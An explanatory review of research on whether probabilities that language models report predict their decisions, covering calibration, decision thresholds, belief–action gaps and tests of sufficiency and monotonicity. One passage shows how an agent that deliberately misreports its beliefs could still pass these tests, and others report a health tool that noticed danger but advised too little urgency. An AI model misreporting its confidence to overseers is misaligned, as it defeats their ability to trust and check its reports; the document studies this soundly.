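# Do probabilities elicited from language models on quiz-style prompts predict their decisions in deployment?

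## Background: asking a model for a probability and watching what it does

People often ask language models for probabilities, such as how likely it is that an answer is right, that a borrower will default, or that a patient needs surgery. Researchers call these elicited probabilities and commonly treat them as the model's beliefs. A belief ordinarily affects what its holder does, which raises the question of whether the probability a model gives on a short test question predicts the decisions the same model makes.

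Suppose a hospital gives a model a patient's notes and asks how likely the patient is to be seriously ill. The model writes 30%. Later, in a fresh conversation, a nurse pastes in the same notes and asks what to do, and the model recommends sending the patient home. Someone who had seen only the 30% would probably have expected more caution, although the two outputs don't contradict each other, since if the 30% is right, seven in ten such patients are not seriously ill.

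Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) found similar behavior in a real product. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, they gave patient descriptions written by clinicians to the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies, the tool recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. In an asthma case, it identified slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing ventilation but then downplayed it, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. The failure rate doesn't generalize far, because the 64 responses cover only two illnesses and asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 failures. For textbook emergencies such as stroke, the tool recommended the emergency department every time. Still, the asthma case shows the pattern at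 issue here, in which a model notes a danger and then doesn't act on it.

### Why anyone wants the number to predict the act

One reason is that a developer might let an agent (a model that takes actions such as running commands or sending messages) proceed only when its stated confidence is above some cutoff, and call a human otherwise. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) point out in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* that researchers mostly test confidence estimates on fixed question sets, and that anyone who applies those estimates to agents assumes that the model acts in line with its beliefs.

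That assumption has some support. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured the confidence of four models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions again with an option to decline. The models behaved as if they compared their confidence with an implicit cutoff and declined when it fell below. Developers would hope for roughly this behavior, although declining a quiz question is very different from stopping halfway through a task.

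People also elicit probabilities to explain a model's behavior and diagnose its faults. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) gives the example of a medical agent that fails to ask a patient follow-up questions. The agent may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may treat bothering the patient as something to avoid. The developer would fix these problems differently, and a trustworthy probability would help tell them apart.

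### Three ways to get a number

A verbalized probability is one that the model writes out as a number or a word, like the 30% in the patient example. Pal and colleagues had each model end its analysis with a number between 0 and 1 and then repeat it on its own so that a program could read it. Kumaran and colleagues used ten classes ranging from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

Models produce text in small units called tokens, and before each one the model assigns a probability, called a token probability, to every token that could come next. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, the model proposes an answer, and researchers then read off the probability it gives to that answer being true. Pal and colleagues ask for a single letter, T or F, and divide the probability of T by the combined probability of T and F. If T gets 0.24 and F gets 0.56,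 with the remainder on other tokens, the result is 0.24/0.80 = 0.3. For answers of several tokens, Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so an answer made of two tokens at 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.6.

Sampling confidence is the share of a model's repeated answers to a question that agree. Pal and colleagues asked a model the same question 100 times with randomness switched on, then had another model count how many answers matched the one produced with randomness switched off. If 72 answers matched, the confidence was 0.72.

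These methods can give different numbers for the same answer, and Kim and Kang show that even the token probability of one fixed answer depends on the text placed before it. In many studies the number is the probability that the model's own answer is correct, while in others it is the probability of an event in the world. Converting between the two is easy for a yes/no question, since 0.7 confidence in "not seriously ill" amounts to 0.3 for serious illness. But when the question is open, 0.7 confidence in one diagnosis doesn't determine how the other 0.3 divides among the alternatives.

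### Scoring the numbers

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. *TCE* (2023), a paper on measuring calibration error, gives the formal condition for a yes/no event $Y$ and a predictor $P$:

$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid P(X) = q) = q \quad \text{for every } q.$$

Of every 100 patients to whom a calibrated model gives 30%, about 30 turn out to be seriously ill.

Few datasets contain enough cases at exactly 30% to check this directly, so researchers group predictions into bins. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, weighted by how many predictions fall in each:

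$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|.$$

*Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) used ten bins, and ten is still a common default. If a model answers 60 questions at 90% confidence and gets 45 right, and answers 40 at 60% confidence and gets 24 right, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0. Weighting each gap by its share of the questions gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) pairs ECE with a reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence, so a perfectly calibrated model lies on the diagonal.

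AUROC, a measure of ranking, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5. If two ill patients get 0.3 and 0.6 and two healthy ones get 0.1 and 0.4, the ill patient has the higher score in three of the four ill-healthy pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. Suppose one patient in ten is seriously ill and a model gives every patient a 10% chance of this. The model is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its probabilities are useless for choosing whom to treat. Conversely, halving every probability a model reports doesn't change its AUROC but can ruin its calibration.

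Good calibration on one kind of question doesn't guarantee good calibration on another. The Anthropic paper found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions, but only when the questions were "in the right format". Measuring calibration also doesn't involve any action by the model, and Pal and colleagues found that better calibration did not reliably bring more consistent behavior.

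### From a probability to an action

To say which action a probability calls for, one also needs to know what mistakes cost. Take the simplest case, with two options: act (send the patient to the emergency department) or hold (send the patient home). Acting on a healthy patient is a false alarm and costs $c_{FP}$, for "false positive". Holding with an ill patient is a miss and costs $c_{FN}$, for "false negative". Correct decisions cost nothing. If the probability of serious illness is $p$, the expected costs are

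$$\text{act: } (1-p)\,c_{FP} \qquad\qquad \text{hold: } p\,c_{FN}.$$

Acting is cheaper when $(1-p)\,c_{FP} < p\,c_{FN}$. Solving for $p$ gives the decision threshold, the probability above which acting has the lower expected cost:

$$p^{*} = \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP} + c_{FN}}.$$

Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a miss has a loss of 4. The threshold for acting is then $p^{*} = 1/(1+4) = 0.2$. At a reported probability of 0.3, the expected loss is 0.7 for acting and 1.2 for holding, so acting is better. Under these losses, the model that wrote 30% and sent the patient home chose the worse option by its own estimate.

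The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. It falls to one in eleven when a miss is ten times as bad, and rises to ten in eleven when a false alarm is ten times as bad.

The best decision at a given probability can change when there are more than two options. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) let models defer a diagnosis as well as make one, and give deferral its own cost. If deferring costs 0.5 in the example, holding is best below a probability of 0.125, acting is best above 0.5, and deferring is best in between, so a patient at 0.3 should wait for another opinion. Many real decisions are closer to this than to the two-option case, so a model reporting 0.3 and not acting is weak evidence of inconsistency until we know what else it could have done.

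### Why the number and the act can disagree

Researchers use the term "belief–action gap" for a mismatch between what a model does and what its estimated beliefs imply it should do. Such a gap can have several causes.

The number a model states may not be its belief. A model can write "30%" because similar texts in its training data contain such figures. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, reports this worry about verbalized probabilities in general. Later training can also distort what a model writes without changing what drives its choices. Kumaran and colleagues found that verbalized and token confidence each captured only part of a richer signal inside the model. Pal and colleagues doubt that a model always has one fixed internal confidence.

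The model's belief may have changed because the nurse's question mentions an action and its stakes, which the hospital's question did not. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) asked six small models for a probability from the evidence alone, then for a probability and a decision from the same evidence with the stakes stated. When the models answered without reasoning first, their reported probabilities moved by roughly 0.16 to 0.24 more than random variation would produce. A shift of that size could lower the patient's probability from 0.3 to below the threshold of 0.2.

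The model may weigh errors differently from the person reading the number. Sending a patient home at a probability of 0.3 is consistent if a miss is less than about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, think this explains much of what ChatGPT Health did. They put the same cases to several models, including GPT-5-mini, which reportedly ran the tool, and asked for probabilities and decisions in separate queries. The probabilities separated emergencies from other cases well, with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99. The tool's published decisions looked like those of a system that gives heavy weight to avoiding unnecessary referrals. This doesn't explain everything, because the tool caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed at the same rate of false alarms. The comparison is also indirect,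 because the tool's exact configuration was secret.

Or the model may fail to apply the rule even though it has everything it needs. In the study of six small models, the prompt stated the costs, yet between a quarter and a half of the decisions made without reasoning contradicted the probability reported in the same response. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise separates wrong beliefs, wrong preferences and a failure to turn the two into action. It describes three cases in which a model navigating a maze-like grid correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then moved that way. Okcu, Wang and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations, so the cases show only that the failure occurs.

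A single decision isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. The model would send the patient home if it believed 0.15 and treated a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm, but also if it believed 0.3 and treated a miss as twice as bad. Researchers therefore collect many cases and look for a pattern. If a model refers nearly everyone above 0.4 and nearly no one below, it acts as though a miss is 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. But that inference assumes the model believes the probabilities it reports, which is the point in question. Yamin, Tang and colleagues address the problem with two conditions that don't require knowing how bad the model considers each error: sufficiency (once the reported probability is known, the action gives no further information about the outcome) and monotonicity (as an event's reported probability rises, choices shift toward the actions the event favors).

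### From quiz to deployment

Studies of this question vary widely in how close they come to deployment, meaning use by real people or organizations with real consequences. We sort them into five steps.

1. A bare question. This is the quiz-style prompt: short and self-contained, with a fixed answer format and no consequences. "How likely is it that this patient needs emergency care?"
2. A one-shot decision with stated payoffs. The prompt describes a case, names the options and gives the cost of each mistake. In one item from the small-model study, a student has passed none of nine courses, unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000. The threshold is 0.091, though the prompt never states it.
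3. A decision without stated payoffs. The model has to supply the costs itself, as in ordinary triage advice. Pal and colleagues offer a search tool for use only when the model is unsure, which leaves open how unsure is unsure enough.
4. A multi-step task in a test environment. Each action changes the situation that the model faces next. Okcu and colleagues have a model fetch a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid, where the researchers know the best move at every point.
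5. Real use. People leave things out and misdescribe their symptoms, typically nobody asks for a probability, and the outcome may never reach anyone who could compare it with one.

The prompt specifies less of the problem at each step down the list. In the later steps, a model often faces open-ended decisions and has to identify the options and the uncertainties itself. Its context also fills up with earlier actions, tool outputs and user messages, some of them wrong, whereas a quiz-style prompt usually contains little besides the question.

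Some studies combine features of two steps. The ChatGPT Health test used a real product, but its messages were exam-like, with instructions to answer with one of four letters and ask no clarifying questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tried to find out how much this mattered, using other models because they didn't have access to the product. On an asthma case of their own, three of five models recommended emergency care in 0 to 24% of runs when they had to pick a letter and in every run when they could answer freely. On the original study's emergency cases, the effect was reversed. Six models gave too little urgency in 17% of responses to the original prompt and in 50% of free-text responses to patient-style messages. All of those free-text failures were recommendations to see someone the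 same day, which graders had to place on a four-point scale with no same-day option. The study's design can't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how it was scored.

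## What a reported probability must satisfy to explain decisions

If a model reports a 30% chance of serious illness and acts on that belief, its decisions over many patients should follow certain patterns, however it weighs false alarms against misses. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin and colleagues derive two such patterns, sufficiency and monotonicity. They also prove that no further test of the reports is possible on a given decision problem without looking inside the model or assuming what it prefers.

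The data for each case have four parts: a description $x$ of the patient, the probability $p$ of illness that the model reports, the action $a$ it chooses when given the same description in a fresh conversation, and the true outcome $\theta$, which is 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not. The model never sees the outcome. The aim is to test whether a reasonable decision maker who believed $p$ could have acted as the model did.

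### Perturbed utility maximizers

In the textbook theory, a decision maker picks the action with the highest expected utility. (Utility measures how good a result is, so a cost is a negative utility.) At belief $p$, the expected utility of action $a$ is

$$v_a(p) = (1-p)\,u(a,0) + p\,u(a,1).$$

Language models rarely behave this cleanly. Ten runs of one prompt might give seven recommendations to treat and three to wait. Yamin and colleagues therefore use a looser standard from economics, the perturbed utility maximizer. This agent chooses a lottery over the actions, with a probability $q_a$ for each, and its lottery solves

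$$q(p) = \arg\max_{\lambda} \Bigl\{ \sum_a \lambda_a v_a(p) - C(\lambda) \Bigr\}.$$

The sum grows as the lottery $\lambda$ puts more weight on good actions. $C$ is a cost that depends only on the lottery. It is strictly convex, meaning that a blend of two different lotteries always has a lower cost than the average of their costs, so each belief has a single best lottery. The definition also requires that the gap in expected utility between at least two actions changes from one case to another. Otherwise the agent's beliefs would not affect its choices.

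The simplest version takes $C(\lambda) = \sum_a \lambda_a \log \lambda_a$, which is lowest when the lottery is even. The solution is then the softmax rule:

$$q_a(p) = \frac{e^{v_a(p)}}{\sum_b e^{v_b(p)}}.$$

With two actions, a softmax agent's log-odds of acting equal the expected utility of acting minus that of holding, so it makes most of its mistakes when this difference is small. If a false alarm loses 1 unit of utility and a miss loses 4, as in the earlier triage example, the difference is $4p - (1-p) = 5p - 1$. The agent acts half the time at the decision threshold of $p = 0.2$ and 62% of the time at $p = 0.3$. If both losses were ten times as large, it would act more than 99% of the time at $p = 0.3$.

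Other choices of $C$ give other kinds of agent. Some have hidden motives, which look to an observer like random shifts in utility. Others incur a penalty for departing from a default policy, much as developers often penalize a language model during training for drifting too far from its earlier version. A model that fails the tests isn't behaving like any agent in this broad class that believes the model's reports.

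The tests don't require knowing the utility function $u$, because the two conditions hold for every $u$ in the class. Utility may depend on the action and the outcome but not on other details of the case. Without this restriction, any behavior would count as rational. For example, suppose a model treats all patients with even record numbers and no others. If we assigned it a utility function that rewards treating those patients and penalizes treating the rest, it would count as a utility maximizer even if it had no belief about illness.

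However, a model can fail this restriction even if its reports are honest. Suppose it treats older patients more readily because it rates a missed illness as more harmful to them. If older patients are also ill more often than younger ones with the same reported probability, the model's treatment decisions will help predict illness even after accounting for its reports, and it will fail. Yamin and colleagues accept this consequence. They argue that no observation could distinguish such an agent from one with extra information about who is ill, so they count the difference as part of its belief.

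### Sufficiency

Proposition 1 states that, for any perturbed utility maximizer, the action and the outcome are independent once we know the agent's belief:

$$a \perp \theta \mid p, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \Pr(a \mid p, \theta) = q_a(p) = \Pr(a \mid p).$$

The agent's belief determines its lottery, and the draw from that lottery is pure chance. Among patients for whom the agent holds the same belief, chance alone determines which ones it treats, so treated and untreated patients should be ill equally often. This argument doesn't use expected utility, and Yamin and colleagues show that it also covers agents who overweight small probabilities or fear losses more than they value gains, as in the psychological model called prospect theory.

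Suppose a model reports a 0.3 probability of illness for each of 200 patients. It treats 100 of them, of whom 45 are ill, and leaves the other 100 untreated, of whom 15 are ill. In total, 60 of the 200 are ill, which is 30%, so the report is perfectly calibrated. But the treated patients are three times as likely to be ill as the untreated ones. Something in the descriptions influenced the model's decisions but not the reported probability. In the paper's phrase, a rational agent that behaved like this must "know more than they say".

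Yamin and colleagues measure the size of such a failure by how much knowing the action improves predictions of the outcome. In this example, predicting 0.3 for everyone gives a mean squared error of 0.21. Predicting 0.45 for the treated and 0.15 for the untreated reduces it to 0.1875, an improvement of about 11%. They also test for independence directly with conditional mutual information, which is zero only if the action adds no information about the outcome beyond what the report provides. Here it is about 0.08 bits.

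Recalibrating the reports can't repair the failure, because any correction that turns 0.3 into another number changes it for all 200 patients alike. If the model had instead reported 0.6 for these patients, and illness were equally common among the treated and the untreated, its report would have been badly calibrated, since 0.6 is far too high, but still sufficient. A benchmark score for calibration therefore provides no evidence about sufficiency.

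A failure doesn't have to mean that the model is hiding something. A model might hold beliefs of 0.26 and 0.34 about two groups of patients, round both to 0.3, and treat the second group more often. If the second group really is ill more often, the action reveals what the rounding removed. Random variation between answers does similar damage, and when Yamin and colleagues repeated a prompt word for word, the reported probabilities had a standard deviation of about 0.1 on average. With enough data, almost any model would fail a strict test of independence, so the size of the failure is more informative than the verdict. (In their medical experiments every model failed, though the strongest ones failed by little.)

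### Monotonicity

A report could be sufficient and still have no influence on what the model does, so the second condition is that choices move with beliefs. When there are two actions, treating a patient or not, the share of patients the model treats should never fall as the reported probability of illness rises. If the model's preferences were reversed, so that illness counted against treatment, the share should never rise.

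Suppose we sort patients into groups with low, middle and high reported probabilities of illness, and the model treats 30%, 50% and 40% of them, respectively. The fall from 50% to 40% rules out a utility function in which illness favors treatment, and the rise from 30% to 50% rules out one in which illness favors leaving the patient alone. The definition excludes a utility function in which illness makes no difference to the choice, which would otherwise fit. Unless the differences between groups are due to chance, no perturbed utility maximizer that believes the reports would behave this way.

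With three or more actions, the share of a single action can fall for good reasons. Suppose that the model can also defer to a specialist:

| Reported probability | Treat | Defer | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Middle | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| High | 40% | 40% | 20% |

The share of patients treated at each risk level is the same as before, but nothing is wrong here. At high risk, some patients are sent to a specialist instead of being treated, and the share who get no help keeps falling as risk rises.

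Proposition 3 handles such cases. Let $d_a = u(a,1) - u(a,0)$ be how much more action $a$ is worth when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy. The condition is that, for every pair of reports $p < p'$,

$$\sum_a q_a(p)\,d_a \;\le\; \sum_a q_a(p')\,d_a.$$

As the report rises, the lottery must shift toward actions that illness favors. Since nobody knows the values $d_a$, Yamin and colleagues set the lowest to 0 and the highest to 1 and use a computer to find the values that fit best. Their statistic is the smallest step, under those values, between neighboring groups with different choice shares. In the two-action example it is −0.1, the unavoidable fall from 50% to 40%. When the specialist is an option it is +0.2, which we get by setting $d_a$ to 1 for treating and deferring and to 0 for leaving.

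Proposition 3 is a special case of a more general condition, cyclic monotonicity (Proposition 2), which also covers outcomes with more than two values. Take any set of beliefs $b_1, \dots, b_M$, arrange them in a circle so that $b_{M+1} = b_1$, and let $q(b)$ and $v(b)$ be the lottery and the expected utilities at belief $b$. Then

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} q(b_m)\cdot\bigl(v(b_m) - v(b_{m+1})\bigr) \ge 0.$$

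The inequality means that passing each lottery to the next belief in the circle can't raise total expected utility. At each belief, the agent prefers the lottery it chose there to the neighboring belief's lottery, after costs. When we add up these preferences around the circle, each lottery's cost appears once on each side and cancels, which leaves the inequality. For a yes/no outcome, expected utility is a straight line in $p$ with slope $d_a$, and applying the inequality to two beliefs gives the condition in Proposition 3.

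### What a model shows by passing

Proposition 5 says that the two conditions together are necessary and sufficient. If a model's data satisfy both, there is a perturbed utility maximizer who believes every reported probability and would produce the same joint distribution of reports, actions and outcomes. (For this result $C$ may be convex without being strictly convex, which lets in the exact utility maximizer, whose $C$ is zero.)

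If monotonicity holds, a theorem by R. Tyrrell Rockafellar implies that some convex cost function makes the observed shares of actions at each report the best lottery for that report. The proof constructs an agent that draws its actions from those shares, using only the report. By sufficiency, the real model's actions also carry no information about the outcome beyond the report, so the agent and the model match on outcomes as well as actions. Yamin and colleagues say that passing the test is closer to a failure to refute the report than to a proof that the model believes it.

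A model that writes down random numbers and treats patients by coin toss passes sufficiency, because its actions carry no information about illness. Yamin and colleagues use this example to show that sufficiency isn't enough on its own. In principle the model also passes monotonicity, because a treated share that stays at 50% never falls. In a finite sample the shares would vary around 50%, and with five groups they would move steadily in one direction only about once in 60 tries. A pass is therefore more convincing when choices change a lot as the reported probability rises.

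An agent that deliberately misreports its beliefs can also meet both conditions. Suppose the softmax agent from above halves every belief before reporting it. Patients with the same report still share the same belief, and a higher report still goes with a higher belief. The agent's log-odds of acting are $5p - 1$, which in terms of the report $r = p/2$ is $10r - 1$. An honest agent that believed $r$ and considered a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm would have the same choice probabilities. An observer who trusted the reports would therefore overestimate, by more than a factor of two, how bad the agent considers a miss relative to a false alarm. The observer could tell from outcomes that the reports are too low, but not whether the agent is misreporting or is honest but miscalibrated.

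More generally, for a yes/no outcome, a model could change its probabilities in any way that keeps their order and still pass both tests. Passing is therefore evidence only that the reported probabilities rank cases in the same order as the model's decisions do. This is a serious gap for a developer who wants an agent to proceed only above 0.8, because that rule depends on the size of the number. Stating in the prompt how bad each kind of mistake would be gives a known threshold to compare with the model's choices, but this helps only if the model uses those weights when it decides.

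A pass also applies only to the decision and the kinds of cases that the researchers tested. An agent with a settled belief about a patient should act on the same probability when the options or the stakes change. Economists call this requirement prize independence, and passing in one task doesn't establish it.

### How researchers elicit beliefs from people

Nobody can observe a person's beliefs directly either, and economists often deal with this by paying for accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe a payment based on the Brier score, a measure of squared error. Someone who announces probability $r$ receives $1 - (1-r)^2$ dollars if the event happens and $1 - r^2$ dollars if it doesn't. A person who really believes $b$ then expects to receive

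$$1 - b(1-b) - (r-b)^2,$$

which is highest at $r = b$. For a belief of 0.3, the honest answer earns 79 cents on average and an answer of 0.5 earns 75. A payment scheme that makes honesty the unique best policy is a strictly proper scoring rule.

The scheme depends on knowing what the person wants, which here is as much money as possible on average. A model can't receive the payment, and Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that it would care about money if it could. Yamin and colleagues tried a prompt announcing that squared error would determine the score, but that gives a model no reason to report honestly unless it wants a good score. Their theory doesn't rely on incentives, and it supports only the weaker conclusion that some set of preferences would explain the reports and the actions together.

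Researchers can estimate a model's choice probabilities directly by giving it the same case many times, each time with no memory of the last. This is harder with people, because they remember earlier questions, and stating a belief can change what they do next. People's reports also depend on how they are asked, even when they are paid. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, Jessica Hullman (2026) recounts an exchange in which a listener objects to the word "beliefs" for language models, and the speaker replies that it isn't clear what people's beliefs are, or that they are consistent.

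### Whether such a report is a belief

Interpretationists would take that reply seriously, because they define belief by behavior. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, who hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes a related account by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, on which people believe something if they are inclined to do what would serve their desires, "whatever they are", if it were true. This account leaves the desires unspecified, just as the theory above leaves the utility function unknown.

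On these views, if a model passed both tests over a wide range of decisions, we would have good reason to think it believes what it reports. The range must be wide because it is easy to find preferences that fit a single task after the fact. In *Do LLMs have beliefs*, a blog post about this research, Wilder points out that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences can rationalize any behavior. Calling something a belief is useful only if we have some standard for what a rational agent would think and do.

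Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that researchers can find stable beliefs in a model from behavior alone. Part of their reason in 2024 was that models did little besides produce text and didn't plan far ahead, which is less true of models that now carry out long tasks with tools. They would look inside the model for a representation of truth that meets four standards. It should be accurate about things the model ought to know, and coherent, which includes obeying the laws of probability and staying the same when a claim is reworded. It should also be uniform, so that one method of reading it works across topics such as cities and numbers, and the model should use it when deciding what to write.

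Herrmann and Levinstein show that accuracy alone can mislead. Earlier researchers had trained a probe, a small separate program that reads a model's internal activity, to tell true statements from false ones, and it was right more than 80% of the time on common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, so the probe had probably learned something that only coincided with truth in the original data. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, consider such internal methods too fragile and would rely on behavior instead.

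Yamin and colleagues present their tests as a way to check the standard of use from outside. The tests don't cover coherence, which is less important for predicting decisions than it looks. Suppose a model reports that 40% of a group of patients smoke, and gives a 0.5 chance of illness for smokers and 0.2 for nonsmokers. For a patient from that group whose smoking status isn't given, it should report $0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.32$. If it reports 0.45 and acts accordingly, its probabilities are incoherent, but the 0.45 may still explain what it does.

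Sceptics think this vocabulary doesn't apply to language models. Herrmann and Levinstein quote the computer scientist Murray Shanahan's remark that "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction", where "it" is a bare language model. On this view, "30%" is just more text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go further and argue that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, which models don't plausibly have. If so, a model that writes "30%" hasn't said anything about the patient.

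Herrmann and Levinstein reply to Shanahan that a system's training goal doesn't settle how the system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans still track the truth in many matters because doing so helped them reproduce. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), likewise find strong evidence that models represent the world internally. They cite a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A probe could read the contents of the squares from the model's activity with an error rate of 1.7%. They think beliefs and desires also require stable enough dispositions to act, and they call the evidence that models have these inconclusive.

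The tests above could refute the sceptical claim that a reported probability is unconnected to the model's other outputs, by showing that it helps predict the model's decisions. It could do so even if the model means nothing by it, just as a barometer reading helps predict rain. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all their results about predicting models' behavior and still deny that models have beliefs. That denial matters little to someone who only wants to know what a model will do.

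People who do attribute beliefs to models disagree about whether a model is the same agent across conversations, and this dispute matters more in practice. In a comment on the blog pauldfr, Goldstein suggests that each conversation with a model is its own agent, with its own beliefs and desires. Yamin and colleagues take the report from one conversation and the decision from another, so on Goldstein's view they compare one agent's report with another agent's decision. Smolin and Wilder found some support for both sides. About half of the variation in a model's probabilities for a single case depended on which passage of its own reasoning it continued from, but answers that followed one passage still helped predict answers that followed another.

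## How wording, scale and format change the probability a model reports

To compare a model's reports with its decisions, a researcher needs one report per case, but the same model gives different numbers for the same case depending on how the researcher asks. Suppose a model reports probabilities of serious illness of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 for Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev, and in separate conversations recommends treatment only for Cleo and Dev. A cutoff of 0.3 predicts all four recommendations. If rewording the question raises every report by 0.2, which is a shift in level, a cutoff of 0.5 predicts the recommendations just as well. If the rewording instead produces 0.4, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, which is a shift in ranking, no cutoff works, because Ana now has a higher probability than Dev but the model recommends treatment for Dev and not for Ana.

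Suppose a model reports a probability for each of four patients and also decides which ones to treat. If a new wording raises or lowers all the probabilities but keeps their order, a cutoff fixed in advance no longer works, but a developer can find a new one by observing some decisions under the new wording. Changing the cutoff can't correct a change in the order, because two wordings that rank the patients differently can't both match the order in which the model would treat them. Rounding also loses information, as when a new wording makes the model report 0.5 for all four patients.

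Most experiments on question wording measure a model's confidence in its answers to quiz questions and test whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. Because these experiments record no decisions, they can show how much the reported probability depends on the wording, but not which version of it, if any, the model would act on.

### The text in front of an answer

Kim and Kang tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets, giving 20 combinations of roughly 700 to 1,200 questions each. Their prompt asked for a short guess and the probability that it was correct. They held the guess, its verbalized probability and its grade fixed, and computed the token probability of the same guess in three contexts. In the bare context, the user's message is the question followed by "Answer:", and the guess opens the model's reply. In the answer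 context, "Answer:" moves from the end of the user's message to the start of the reply. The guess context uses the original prompt and starts the reply with "Guess:", as when the model produced the guess.

Switching from the bare context to the guess context changed the gap in expected calibration error (ECE) between verbalized and token probabilities by 0.287 on average, nearly as much as the average gap in the bare context (0.304). In 8 of the 20 combinations, the method that looked better calibrated in the bare context looked worse in the guess context. Earlier studies disagree about which method is better, which may partly reflect differences in where they read the token probability.

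To find out which part of the prompt mattered, Kim and Kang added its parts one at a time. The guesses are the same in every row:

| User's message | Reply starts with | Mean token probability | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and "Answer:" | the guess | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| Question alone | "Answer:" | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| Instruction to give only a short guess | "Answer:" | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| Original prompt without the request for a probability | "Guess:" | 0.663 | 0.759 |
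| Full original prompt | "Guess:" | 0.732 | 0.757 |

Moving "Answer:" had little effect. Asking for only a short guess tripled the mean token probability and improved its ranking of answers from barely better than chance to fairly good. Asking for a probability raised the mean by another 0.07 but did not change AUROC, which suggests that it shifted only the level of the token probabilities.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) note in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* that chat models often open a reply with "Certainly" or "Sure". This is probably why the instruction matters so much. After a bare question, the token probability of "Paris" depends partly on how likely the model is to start with the answer, which has little to do with whether Paris is right.

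Token probabilities shift too much between contexts for a fixed cutoff to work. In the bare context, the mean token probability was below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations, while in the guess context it was above accuracy in all 20. Answers that the model had produced in the guess context also scored 0.187 higher there than answers the same model gave to the same questions under a different prompt. In the bare context, the two sets scored almost the same. Kim and Kang recommend measuring the token probability, and setting any cutoff, under the prompt in which it will be used.

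The shift was at least as large in four bigger models, up to 72 billion parameters, but smaller in base models, which have not been trained for chat. It was also smaller when the models chose a lettered option, probably because both prompts then asked for a single letter. In that format, the method with the better AUROC never changed. Kim and Kang tested no closed models and none that reasoned before answering.

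### Whose answer the model is rating

Kim and Kang tested verbalized probabilities differently. They wrote an answer after "Guess:" themselves, without saying where it came from, and had the model add only the probability. Correct answers got only 0.056 more than plausible wrong ones taken from another model. The wrong answer got the higher probability in 22% of pairs, and the two tied in 46%. On trivia questions with several accepted spellings, the dataset's main spelling got 0.114 more than an equally correct alternative. Content still affected the probabilities, since answers of an obviously wrong kind got only 0.18 on average. But among plausible answers, spelling could affect the probability more than correctness did, which makes the probabilities less reliable for ranking answers.

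Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence in the same answer changes with who appears to have given it. They gave six open models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 subjects. They presented each of the four options either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, then asked for the model's confidence in it. Confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. The difference was 16 percentage points when they read confidence from the tokens for true and false, 18 when the model wrote a percentage, and 27 when it chose a phrase such as "somewhat high". GPT-5.2, the only closed model they tested, showed the same bias, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points.

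They call this an ownership bias and suggest that the model is more confident in an answer because it treats the answer as its own. The two versions also differed slightly in wording, with "your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other, so the position in the chat may not explain all of the difference. In Kim and Kang's test, where nobody claimed authorship, models still gave their own wrong answers a probability 0.044 higher than another model's wrong answers to the same questions. That smaller effect could be due only to a model agreeing with itself.

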